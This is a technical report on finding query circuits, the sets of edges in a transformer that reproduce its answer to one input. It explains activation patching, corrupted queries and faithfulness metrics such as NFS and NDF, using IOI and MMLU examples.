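# Query circuits in language models: finding the sub-network behind one answer, and why edge scores from a single input are fragile

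## Circuits in a transformer and the circuit for one query

A query circuit is a small set of connections inside a language model that still reproduces the model's answer to one input when every other connection is disrupted. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) named the search for such sets. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to recover the algorithms a trained network has learned, roughly as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. They have mostly looked for the circuit behind a whole type of problem, such as the one a small model uses to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Such a circuit may be little help to a clinician who wants to know why a model recommended surgery for a particular patient.

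### From tokens to logits

A transformer language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and then computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

This report uses one example from Wu and Barez throughout. The prompt begins "When Amy and Laura got a snack at the house" and ends "Laura decided to give it to". The natural next word is "Amy". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), and they have studied it more than almost any other, partly because very small models can do it. GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, got 92% of such prompts right in the tests that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) ran for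 *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods.

To put a number on the model's preference, take the difference between two logits:

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{Amy}) - \text{logit}(\text{Laura})$$

This logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it partly because it also exposes components that push against the right answer. For multiple-choice questions, Wu and Barez use the logit of the correct option's letter minus the average logit of the wrong ones. L is negative when the model prefers a wrong answer, and a query circuit then has to reproduce the mistake. These measures apply to a single next token, and Wu and Barez concede that no circuit method, including theirs, yet handles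 an answer several tokens long.

Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, sit between the tokens and the logits. An attention head moves information from one position in the prompt to another. For example, a head can bring information from the position of "Amy" to the final "to", where the model has to predict a name. An MLP block works on each position separately. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads followed by one MLP block.

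How these components connect matters most for circuits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description that nearly everyone now uses. At each position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Every head and every MLP block reads this vector, computes an output from it, and adds that output back in. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components so far.

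### Splitting the sum into edges

Call each head and each MLP block a node, and write $z_u$ for the output of node $u$. The input to a later node $v$ is

$$\sum_{u \text{ before } v} z_u$$

with the token vectors counted as the output of a first node. In the model's actual code, $v$ only ever receives the total. But a total has terms, and one can change the term $z_u$ in the sum that goes to $v$ while leaving it alone in the sums that go to every other node. That term is the edge from $u$ to $v$. The name for this bookkeeping is the residual rewrite, and it leaves the model's outputs exactly as they were. (The split is exact for the sum itself. Each node also rescales the sum before using it, a step that Elhage and colleagues set aside in their simplified account.)

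Edges can skip layers. A head in the first layer has an edge to a head in the last, and to everything in between, as Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) explain in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Replacing an edge is also more precise than replacing a node's whole output, because it changes what only one receiver gets, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Replacing the whole output changes what every later node receives, and the side effects are hard to follow.

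This precision requires many edges. A head takes its input through three channels, called query, key and value (this "query" is unrelated to the prompt under study), and each channel has its own edge from each earlier node. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, with 31,320 into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final logits. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the Meta model that Wu and Barez use for harder questions, has 16 layers of 32 heads and 386,713 edges. The number of edges is roughly one and a half times the square of the number of heads, whatever the parameter count, so GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, has more edges (2,235,025) than the much larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct (1,592,881).

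### Running a circuit

A circuit is a subset of these edges. Testing one requires choosing what the edges outside it should carry. Setting them to zero is a poor choice because it may push a node far outside its normal range, and the model can then break even where the missing input was unimportant. The usual solution is to take their values from a second prompt, the corrupted query, which resembles the original but lacks the decisive information. For the running example, Wu and Barez keep the opening and change the ending to "Nicholas decided to give it to". Neither Amy nor Laura then appears twice, so the sentence gives no reason to prefer one over the other. For a similar pair of sentences, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the two names as roughly equally probable after the change.

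The test then takes two passes through the model. On the first pass, run the corrupted query and store the output $z'_u$ of every node. On the second, run the original query, but assemble the input to each node $v$ as

$$\sum_{u} \Big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\Big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. Finally, compare the resulting L with the L of the untouched model. If the two are close, the circuit is faithful (two scores, NFS and NDF, turn "close" into a number).

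In this formula, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the current, partly corrupted pass. As Hanna and colleagues mention in a footnote, this can differ from the output of $u$ in an ordinary run on the original query. In an invented example, an early head A detects that "Laura" occurs twice, a later head B uses that signal to turn attention away from Laura, and B's output goes to the logits. Suppose a circuit contains the edges from A to B and from B to the logits but leaves out every edge into A. Then A receives only Nicholas inputs and produces its Nicholas output, so the two edges in the circuit carry no information from the original query. That information can reach the answer only along an unbroken chain of circuit edges. Hanna and colleagues therefore prune any node that has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

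With every edge in the circuit, the procedure is an ordinary run on the Laura sentence, and with none it is an ordinary run on the Nicholas sentence. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that a circuit given the corrupted query produces the same result as the full model, whichever edges it contains, because live and stored values are the same everywhere. The circuit and the full model can therefore differ only in how they respond to the change from Nicholas to Laura.

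One could also do the reverse, running the Nicholas sentence and inserting Laura values at the circuit's components. Miller and colleagues warn that the inserted information can then leak out through edges outside the circuit, so the result no longer tests the circuit alone. The two-pass procedure above avoids this leak, but its weakness is that a node may receive a blend of Laura and Nicholas outputs that no single sentence would generate, even though each term in the sum is a value the model produces for some sentence or mixture.

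### What makes it a query circuit

Given a query $q$, a model with edge set $E$, an edge budget $N$, and a function $F$ that scores each circuit's faithfulness on $q$, the task is to find a set $E_q \subset E$ of $N$ edges with a high $F$. Wu and Barez judge a search method by the average of $F$ over many queries, each with its own circuit, and repeat the comparison at a range of budgets.

The definition doesn't require the circuit to be unique or minimal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that in most work on circuits, researchers don't claim minimality either. Checking every candidate would be infeasible, because the number of ways to choose 1,000 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 Small has more than 1,900 digits. Practical methods therefore score each edge separately and keep those with the highest scores. Much of what follows describes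 how this shortcut fails.

A capability circuit uses the same edges and is run the same way, but it has to reproduce the model's behaviour over a whole dataset of prompts that need the same skill. Researchers average each edge's score over the dataset and build one circuit from the averages. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the "task" is defined only by the dataset, and that finding one circuit for it assumes the model uses one mechanism throughout. Miller and colleagues tested the best-known IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small and found that it matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The IOI circuit therefore may not explain why the model answered "Amy" here. Researchers would also have to test whether a circuit for the Amy prompt works for a sentence about Paul and Ruth.

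A query circuit also differs from input attribution, an older family of methods that scores each token in the prompt for its influence on the output. For the running example, input attribution might give the second "Laura" the highest score, and the scores would look the same whether the model compared the two occurrences of "Laura" through one head or forty. The circuit identifies the components that pass the information along but usually leaves out which words it came from, so neither replaces the other. Some researchers obtain single-prompt circuits from a replacement model, a second network trained to imitate the activity inside the first, but the edges of a query circuit all belong to the original model.

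### The corrupted query decides what the circuit explains

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an original prompt, "Angela Merkel is the leader of", and a corrupted one, "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping values between the two runs locates the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses the components that establish that the answer is a country or that the sentence is about politics, because both prompts depend on them equally.

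They also list several corruptions of an IOI sentence and what each one traces. Carried over to Amy and Laura, with the three names in order of appearance, part of their list looks like this:

| Names in the corrupted query | Expected answer | What the comparison traces |
|---|---|---|
| Amy, Laura, Nicholas | neither name favoured | the fact that a name repeats at all |
| Amy, Laura, Amy | Laura | which name is the indirect object, and where it stands |
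| Laura, Amy, Amy | Laura | which name is the indirect object, its place held fixed |
| Paul, Ruth, Nicholas | neither name favoured | all the components that depend on the names |

All four would be reasonable corruptions of the same prompt, but there is no reason to expect them to give the same circuit. The choice of L matters too, because the metric, like the corrupted input, helps define the task, as Mueller and colleagues observe. If L compares Amy with Nicholas instead of Laura, the circuit has to reproduce a different contrast.

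The choice of corrupted query matters more for multiple-choice questions, since answering one involves several different steps. One of Wu and Barez's examples asks what is true of a type-Ia supernova and offers four statements labelled (A) to (D). Their corrupted query keeps the statements and labels but replaces the question stem with "Which is the most possible answer?" The two runs then differ only in whether the model has a real question to answer, and the edges that matter are those that connect the question to the options.

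The MIB benchmark corrupts such questions differently. One of its items asks how a tiger gets stripes, and the correct option is (D), from its parents. The benchmark's variants relabel the options from letters to digits, substitute random letters, or move the correct option to another position. The correct answer is "from its parents" in every variant, and only its label changes. The model's factual recall about tigers is much the same in both runs, so it contributes little to the difference between them. Wu and Barez conclude that circuits found this way consist mainly of edges for matching labels and include little of the factual recall.

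That follows fairly directly from how Mueller and colleagues build the pairs, and it is a good reason to prefer stem replacement if the aim is to explain how the model used the question. Their choice was a practical one, because science questions share no sentence pattern in which to swap a single word. Their simpler questions about the colours of objects do share a pattern, and for these they also offer corruptions that change the content. Stem replacement has a limitation too. A model may favour one of the four options even without a question, and since the corrupted run already contains that preference, the circuit doesn't have to account for it.

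Bian, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IBCircuit*, avoid hand-designed corrupted queries. They optimise the whole circuit at once under an information-bottleneck principle, which favours keeping the information that the output needs and discarding the rest. They report smaller and more faithful circuits than earlier methods found on IOI and on the year-completion task. Something still has to replace the discarded information, so automating the disruption does not answer Miller and colleagues' argument. They argue that a set of prompts does not by itself determine a best circuit, and that one also has to specify how to disrupt the other components.

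### Trivial circuits and invisible edges

The full model is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself, so a faithfulness score means very little without an edge count. The budget $N$ therefore matters as much in the definition as $F$ does, but no principle fixes its value. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits with 1–2% of the edges that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. The MIB benchmark combines results for circuits from 0.1% of the edges up to the whole model, so that no single cut-off decides the ranking.

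Other edges would be left out at any budget. If a node produces the same output for both prompts, then $z_u = z'_u$, the two terms in the formula are equal, and it makes no difference whether the edge belongs to the circuit. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they know exactly, because researchers compiled it from a program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges gives a head information it needs about token positions. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing that edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit. Replacing the value with zeros makes the computation fail, so under that method the edge is included.

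This is why the algorithms Conmy and colleagues tested had appeared to miss the edge. They had counted it as part of the true circuit but searched with values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues used the same kind of values to define the true circuit and to search for it. After they adapted two of the three algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

In the Amy prompt, the invisible part is probably substantial. Both sentences need a name at the end, and the components that produce a name there, rather than "the" or "her", behave much the same in both. A query circuit for this prompt therefore explains why the model predicted Amy over Laura, given that a name was coming. The circuit couldn't run by itself, because when 1% of the edges reproduce the answer, the other 99% still deliver their Nicholas values to every node, and those values include much of what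 the model needs to handle an English sentence.

### One edge, every token position

The model computes the connection from one head to another at every token in the prompt. An ordinary circuit treats these copies as a single edge, so it includes all of them or none. If the useful signal passes from head A to head B only at the second "Laura", the circuit must also let A's output through to B at "snack" and "house".

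In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two errors this lumping causes in the search. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, its summed score can be near zero, and the search discards it. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at the only position that matters. To measure the first error on IOI in GPT-2 Small, they ranked the edges once allowing cancellation between positions and once preventing it, and the two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries. Using one ranking method on different subsets of the data gave a difference of only 3.9%. The corresponding figures for the second error were 17.5% and 3.6%.

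Their remedy is to treat each head at each position as a separate node. This requires new edges for attention, which run from the key and value at an earlier position to the head at a later one. A circuit can then show that a head at the final "to" uses information from the position of "Amy". On the year-completion task, the position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

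How much of the score is lost by lumping positions together probably depends on the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied five models on prompts with a repeated prefix. It reports that cancellation between opposite signs removes 7–13% of the total score, and that 64–74% of the total is at the one position where the model makes its prediction. This result is not necessarily milder than that of Haklay and colleagues, because the two measure different things. Cancellation can leave most of the total intact and still change the order of the top edges, and that order determines which edges get into a small circuit.

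The position-aware approach should be easier in one respect for a single query, because it needs no averaging over a dataset. To average, Haklay and colleagues first have to match positions across sentences of different lengths. They do this with a schema, a set of labels for stretches of text such as the name of the event in "The war lasted from". A single query's tokens must still line up with those of the corrupted query. They do for Laura and Nicholas if each name is one token, but they generally do not when a short generic stem replaces a long question. Wu and Barez use ordinary edges, and their count of 386,713 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct covers all positions at once. Such a circuit for the Amy prompt can show that one head feeds another, but not whether it does so at "Laura" or at "to".

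## Measuring whether a circuit reproduces one answer

Suppose a search returns 1,000 edges for the Amy prompt. To judge the circuit they form, we need three values of L: $L_{\text{full}}$ from the full model on the original query, $L_{\text{corr}}$ from the full model on the corrupted query, and $L_{\text{circ}}$ from the circuit. A circuit with no edges produces $L_{\text{corr}}$, so we score a circuit only by how far it moves L from $L_{\text{corr}}$ towards $L_{\text{full}}$.

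### The share of the effect a circuit recovers

The Normalized Faithfulness Score (NFS) expresses that credit as a fraction:

$$\text{NFS} = \frac{L_{\text{circ}} - L_{\text{corr}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corr}}}$$

Suppose the full model's logit difference in favor of "Amy" is 3 on the Laura sentence and 0 on the Nicholas sentence. A circuit with an L of 2.4 then has an NFS of 0.8. The empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1, but other circuits can fall outside that range. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out edges that reduce L, and it scores below 0 if it makes L negative.

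The score also depends on how the researcher disrupts the edges outside the circuit. In the original study, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes to the method. Disrupting edges instead of whole nodes raised the figure substantially. The figure fell when they took replacement values from one other prompt instead of an average over many, and when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies.

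For a capability circuit, researchers usually sum L over the whole dataset and compute one ratio from the totals, so a single odd prompt has little influence. A query circuit needs a ratio for its own query, so judging a search method means averaging those ratios across queries. Miller and colleagues tried both calculations on the IOI circuit and got substantially higher percentages by averaging the ratios. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

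Averaging also lets opposite errors cancel. Two circuits with NFS values of 3 and −1 average to a perfect 1, although neither is any good. This rarely matters on IOI, where Wu and Barez find that NFS mostly stays between 0 and 1. It does matter on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Even averaged over the 152 astronomy questions, NFS swings widely as the circuits grow, so the average doesn't show whether adding edges helps.

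### From CMD to NDF

While building the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help a model do well, and others wanted every component that affects its behaviour, including the harmful ones. The benchmark has a measure for each. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of NFS against circuit size, so it rewards overshooting. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1:

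$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - \text{NFS}(C_k)\right| dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit with a fraction $k$ of the model's edges, and 0 is the best possible result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, describes CMD as testing whether a circuit has the same strength of preference as the full model. This suits query circuits, which have to reproduce the model's weak preferences and mistakes as well as its good answers.

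In practice, Mueller and colleagues test ten sizes and join the results with straight lines. Because the integral runs over $k$ itself, circuits with up to 2% of the edges account for only about 2% of its range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing until they held half the edges, and everything only at 100%, would have a CMD of 0.75. The benchmark's baselines that select edges at random scored between 0.68 and 0.75. So CMD separates good methods from random ones, but we can learn little from it about circuits of the size people hope to read.

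*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also argues that NFS and CMD can penalize a method for a correct finding. Many methods rank edges by the absolute size of their scores, so a method that correctly finds edges working against the right answer will include them in the circuit, which can lower NFS and worsen CMD.

Wu and Barez take the quantity inside the integral, apply it to one circuit at one size, and turn it into a score where higher is better. They call the result Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

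$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{circ}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corr}}}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The link with NFS takes one line of algebra. Subtract NFS from 1 and put everything over the same denominator:

$$1 - \text{NFS} = \frac{(L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corr}}) - (L_{\text{circ}} - L_{\text{corr}})}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corr}}} = \frac{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{circ}}}{L_{\text{full}} - L_{\text{corr}}}$$

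Therefore

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|1 - \text{NFS}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

NDF equals NFS when NFS is between 0 and 1, equals 2 − NFS when NFS is between 1 and 2, and is 0 otherwise. The two circuits with NFS of 3 and −1 now have an average NDF of 0, as they should.

### Three marketing questions

Wu and Barez illustrate the difference with three questions from MMLU's marketing category, which they gave to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Here L is the usual multiple-choice difference, computed from probabilities instead of logits.

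| Question | Edges in circuit | $L_{\text{full}}$ | $L_{\text{corr}}$ | $L_{\text{circ}}$ | NFS | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

The published values of L are rounded, so recomputing the scores from them gives slightly different results.

The model does badly on question 1 whether it sees the real question or the corrupted version, and L differs by only 0.12 between the two runs. The circuit moves L by 0.26 from the corrupted value, which gives an NFS of 0.26/0.12, or about 2.17. The circuit's L differs from the model's own L by 0.14, which is more than 0.12, so NDF is 0.

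On question 2, the model favours the correct option more on the corrupted query, which lacks the real question, than on the original. The gain that NFS divides by is therefore −0.22. The circuit, which contains nearly two-thirds of the model's edges, lowers L by 0.30, so NFS is about 1.36. Read as the share of performance recovered, that score would mean the circuit outdoes the model, but the circuit favours the correct option less than the model does. NDF uses only the size of the difference between the circuit's L and the model's, which is 0.08, relative to the 0.22 gap between the two queries. These rounded figures give an NDF of 0.64, while the published score is 0.68.

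On question 3, the model gives the correct answer a very high probability. It already favours that answer without a real question, which Wu and Barez attribute to position bias, a tendency to favour options in certain positions. The circuit instead favours a wrong answer and scores 1.09 below the model. Its NFS, calculated from the rounded figures, is about −1.53, and its NDF is 0.

### What NDF conceals

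The circuits for questions 1 and 3 both have an NDF of 0, but the first misses the model's L by 0.14 and the second by 1.09. A miss of 0.14 on question 3, where the gap between the two runs is 0.43, would give an NDF of 0.67. NDF limits how much a small gap can distort an average, but it still divides by that gap. If L were 2.00 on the original query and 1.95 on the corrupted one, a circuit with an L of 2.06 would score 0 despite being nearly right. If the two runs gave the same L, the score would be undefined.

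A score of 0 is defensible here because NDF reaches 0 exactly when the circuit is at least as far from the full model as the empty circuit is. Such a circuit explains none of the difference between the query and its corrupted version. On question 1, the empty circuit misses by 0.12, and the 5,000-edge circuit misses by more. But when the difference between the two queries is tiny, there is little to explain, and the corrupted query may be at fault.

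One alternative is to drop the denominator. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) measures faithfulness as the absolute or squared difference between the model's score and the circuit's. This avoids dividing by a number near zero, but the result has no natural scale, so an error of 0.5 logits could be trivial on one query and serious on another. Researchers can also exclude prompts with a small gap. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched for circuits only on pairs of prompts whose two values of L differed by more than 0.5. This works when researchers build their own dataset, but it doesn't help a clinician whose query has a small gap.

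Clipping hides information too. An NFS of −1.57 and one of −50 both become 0, and an undershoot at 0.7 gets the same score as an overshoot at 1.3. These two errors would suggest different repairs, since the overshooting circuit may lack edges that hold the answer back. Clipping also raises the average score of useless circuits. On MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Wu and Barez find that randomly chosen circuits have an average NDF of 0.1–0.2. They attribute this to a few questions where a useless circuit's output still lands near the model's. Because bad misses count as 0 instead of going negative, they don't cancel out these chance matches. An average of 0.6 on these questions should therefore be compared with 0.1 or 0.2, not 0. Publishing the three values of L beside each score, as Wu and Barez do for the marketing questions, would remove most of these ambiguities.

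### Sample 78

How much of the instability comes from bad circuits, and how much from the denominator? Wu and colleagues studied this with a score they call unfaithfulness:

$$U = \left|1 - \text{NFS}\right|$$

NDF is therefore 1 − min(U, 1), and U keeps the large values that NDF clips. In the main example, GPT-2 Small predicts a singular or plural verb. The original query has the form "The [plural noun] from the [plural noun]", as in "The keys from the drawers". The corrupted query makes the first noun singular. L is the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

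They found a separate circuit for each sentence, using their own scoring rule, CEAP, and a target of 826 edges (2.5% of the model's edges). Because each circuit came from its own sentence, averaging over other sentences could not explain a bad score. Most circuits still had low unfaithfulness, but the one for sample 78 reached about 20. Oddly, with just 31 edges, the unfaithfulness for that sample was only 0.267, which corresponds to an NDF of 0.73, and with more edges it rose sharply to about 80.

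L is a difference of two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the circuit's L can differ from the model's by at most 2. For U to reach 80, the denominator must have been at most 2/80, or 0.025, so changing the noun from singular to plural barely altered the model's preference. Across the sentences of this pattern, Wu and colleagues found that when the denominator was smaller, the unfaithfulness tended to be larger, but the undivided difference between circuit and model tended to be smaller. The circuits with the worst scores therefore tended to be fairly close to the model in absolute terms.

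A small denominator is only part of the explanation, because U would stay the same if the circuit's error shrank in proportion to the model's response. Wu and colleagues attribute the lack of proportional shrinkage to a mechanism they call selective contribution scaling. Under their scoring rule, the scores of any set of edges that carries all the information to the output add up to the model's whole response. A stronger response therefore requires larger scores on some edges, and they find that the increase goes mostly to the edges that already rank highest, while the scores of the many weak edges hardly change.

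Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top 826 edges have scores totalling 10 on a sentence with a strong response, and the remaining edges total 1. On a sentence with a weak response, the totals are 1 and 0.8. The top 826 edges then account for 91% of the total score on the first sentence but only 56% on the second. The circuit for the second sentence leaves out slightly less in absolute terms but a much larger share.

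The evidence for this account is a set of rank correlations between these quantities, which Wu and colleagues computed on three tasks in two small models. Most of the trends are in the predicted direction, but many are not statistically significant, especially where nearly every circuit is already faithful. On the year-completion task, the undivided error rises and then falls as the response gets larger, so they excluded the sentences with the strongest responses from that check.

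They conclude that the variation in scores between samples is "largely benign", caused more by the metric than by missing edges. For sentences like sample 78, that seems right as a warning against calling the circuit a catastrophe, but it doesn't make the circuit a good explanation. If the model's response is small and the circuit's error is many times larger, the circuit has not accounted for the response, however close the two outputs look. Selective contribution scaling even implies that a circuit of fixed size omits proportionally more of what matters when the response is weak. The argument also doesn't cover every bad score. Question 3 in the marketing example has a denominator of 0.43, and its circuit gets the answer wrong.

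The same paper proposes a remedy for the jumps between sizes. *Pessimistic* unfaithfulness at size $m$ is the worst value at that size or any larger one:

$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{m \le \hat{m} \le |E|} U(\hat{m})$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. By construction it never gets worse as the circuit grows. For sample 78 it replaces the flattering 0.267 at 31 edges with about 80. The reasoning is that a small circuit may match the model on one sentence by luck, while a larger one, whose behaviour is closer to the model's overall, happens to miss on that sentence.

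Pessimistic unfaithfulness is a sensible way to reduce noise in a study of many samples. It is harder to defend as a judgment of one particular circuit, because the score for the 31 edges also counts failures that occur when later edges are added. Even if those 31 edges really were the mechanism, they would still get a bad score. The metric is better suited to measuring how consistently a ranking of edges leads to faithful circuits.

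For averages over many samples, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the responses first and dividing once, so that samples with weak responses count for less. This avoids the extreme scores that come from dividing by a weak response, but overshoots and undershoots can cancel again. Adding up the absolute errors before dividing would avoid both problems, but it would still give weak queries little weight, which is a drawback if every user wants an explanation for their own query.

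### Does the model fail without the circuit?

NFS, NDF and unfaithfulness all measure sufficiency, meaning whether the circuit's edges reproduce the answer when every other edge carries corrupted values. Testing necessity means corrupting the values on the circuit's edges instead, leaving the other edges unchanged, and checking whether the model still gives the answer. The edges outside the circuit are called its complement, so a circuit is necessary if its complement has a low score.

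Wu and Barez ran this test on their query circuits and found low NDF for the complements throughout. They take this as support for the circuits' necessity, and a low score does rule out an intact second route to the answer among the remaining edges. But the complements scored low for every search method, including those whose circuits reproduce the answer poorly. Wu and Barez acknowledge this and explain that a low score for both a circuit and its complement only means that neither works alone. The test therefore can't show which method found the better circuit.

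A result from Punzo and colleagues suggests why. They studied whether a model continues a phrase such as "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person or a thing. In three of their four models, a circuit needed 7–13% of the edges to reach a faithfulness of 85%, and in the fourth it needed 1.74%. Yet disrupting only the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four. If disrupting so few edges can break the behaviour, the complement of any circuit that includes them will fail, even if the search method chose the circuit's thousands of other edges badly.

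The scores also cluster near zero. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, disrupting the circuit reduced the model's accuracy to 0% in 69 of 75 cases and to 0.44% in the other six. These results confirm that the circuits matter, but the scores differ too little to be much use for comparing them.

A necessity test is more informative with a control. Punzo and colleagues disrupted other sets of 20 edges and saw no comparable damage, which shows that the top 20 matter more than the edges in those sets. Removing any large part of a network lowers accuracy somewhat, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared each circuit of whole components with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the circuit usually did more damage than removing its control.

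They then removed the circuit for a different task, which is a harder comparison. With circuits found by EAP-IG, a standard method that scores edges from gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Removing a circuit may therefore break an answer only because it removes components that every answer needs. For the Amy prompt, the equivalent control would be to disrupt a circuit found for an unrelated query. The overlap between those circuits could well be smaller, because edges are finer units than whole components.

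A circuit can also be a correct account of one mechanism and fail the necessity test. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the IOI circuit, describes a model with two identical circuits that share no parts. Either one is sufficient, and removing either leaves the other to give the answer. An explanation that names only one is faithful but incomplete. The paper therefore defines a stricter standard, completeness. Take any subset $K$ of the circuit $C$, remove it from both the circuit and the full model $M$, and compare their performance $F$. The difference

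$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

should be small for every $K$. In the model with duplicate circuits, removing all of the first circuit leaves nothing of $C$ but a working model, and the gap exposes the omission.

A circuit of 1,000 edges has about $10^{301}$ subsets, too many to check individually for completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) instead removes the whole circuit and tests whether the rest of the model, its complement, can still produce the answer. This substitute takes far less computation, and it detects a complete duplicate of the circuit elsewhere in the model. It can miss an important edge outside the circuit that only helps produce the answer when the circuit is present, because the complement fails with or without that edge. Hanna and colleagues add that many different circuits may be equally faithful, whereas one that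 is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique.

### What one matching number leaves untested

Even a perfect NDF on a multiple-choice question doesn't guarantee that the circuit picks the model's answer. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct option, and suppose the four options' probabilities add up to 1. Then

$$L = p - \frac{1-p}{3} = \frac{4p - 1}{3}$$

so L depends on nothing but $p$. A model that gives the options 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, with the correct one first, has an L of 0.2. So does a circuit that gives them 40%, 60%, 0% and 0%. Its NDF is 1, and it picks a different option. The logit version that Wu and Barez use in their main experiments has the same gap, because it averages over the wrong options. The gap matters most when the model is wrong. A circuit can then match L without making the model's particular mistake, which may be exactly what the user wanted to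 understand.

Checking that the circuit and the model rank the same option first would catch this with little computation. The KL divergence is a fuller check because it compares their probability distributions over every possible next token. Wu and colleagues tried it, but rounding turned some tiny probabilities into zeros, which made the divergence infinite.

It is harder to rule out that a circuit matches the model by coincidence. A search makes thousands of choices about which edges to keep, and the test compares one number. Wu and colleagues picture the model and the circuit as two curves over all possible inputs, which may cross at the query and be far apart everywhere else. Such a crossing has less effect on a capability circuit's score, which covers many prompts. A query circuit is usually evaluated on the same input used to compute its edge scores, and the risk of a coincidental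 match grows if the search also uses NDF to choose among candidates. One simple check is to make the same harmless edit to the original and corrupted queries, such as changing "house" to "school". The model should still prefer "Amy", but a circuit that matched it only by luck may not.

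## Scoring edges from one query and building a circuit from the scores

To find the 1,000 edges that best reproduce GPT-2 Small's answer to the Amy prompt, researchers need to rank all 32,491 edges. Nearly all the rankings are based on how far L falls when a single edge carries its Nicholas value and nothing else changes.

### The indirect effect of an edge

That quantity is the edge's indirect effect. For an edge $e$ and a query $q$,

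$$a_e = L(q) - L\big(q \mid \text{do}(e \leftarrow e')\big)$$

where $e'$ is the value the edge carries on the corrupted query. The "do" is notation from the study of causality for a value that the researcher sets by hand. If L is 3 on the Laura sentence and 2.6 after the replacement, the edge scores 0.4. An edge with a positive score supports "Amy", and an edge with a negative score favours "Laura".

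The order of subtraction is a convention that varies between papers and sometimes within one. Wu and Barez define the indirect effect as the corrupted value of L minus the original one, which gives helpful edges negative scores, but their formula for estimating it from gradients subtracts in the opposite order. Hanna and colleagues give helpful edges positive scores by measuring the change in a loss, which is L with its sign flipped, while the formula that Li and Subramani use gives them negative scores. The sign doesn't affect a method that ranks edges by absolute size. But a method that keeps the highest signed scores would, under the wrong convention, build its circuit from the edges that hurt the answer. In every formula below, a positive score means a helpful edge.

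Activation patching measures the effect exactly:

1. Run the corrupted query and store the output $z'_u$ of every node.
2. Run the original query and record L.
3. Run the original query again. In the sum that node $v$ receives, replace $z_u$ with $z'_u$, keep $z_u$ in the sums that go to all other nodes, and let everything after $v$ recompute.
4. Subtract the new L from the old one.

Steps 1 and 2 run once for all edges, but step 3 needs a separate pass for each one. Step 3 also corrupts only one edge and leaves the other 32,490 intact. Testing a circuit is nearly the reverse, because researchers corrupt all 31,491 edges outside a 1,000-edge circuit.

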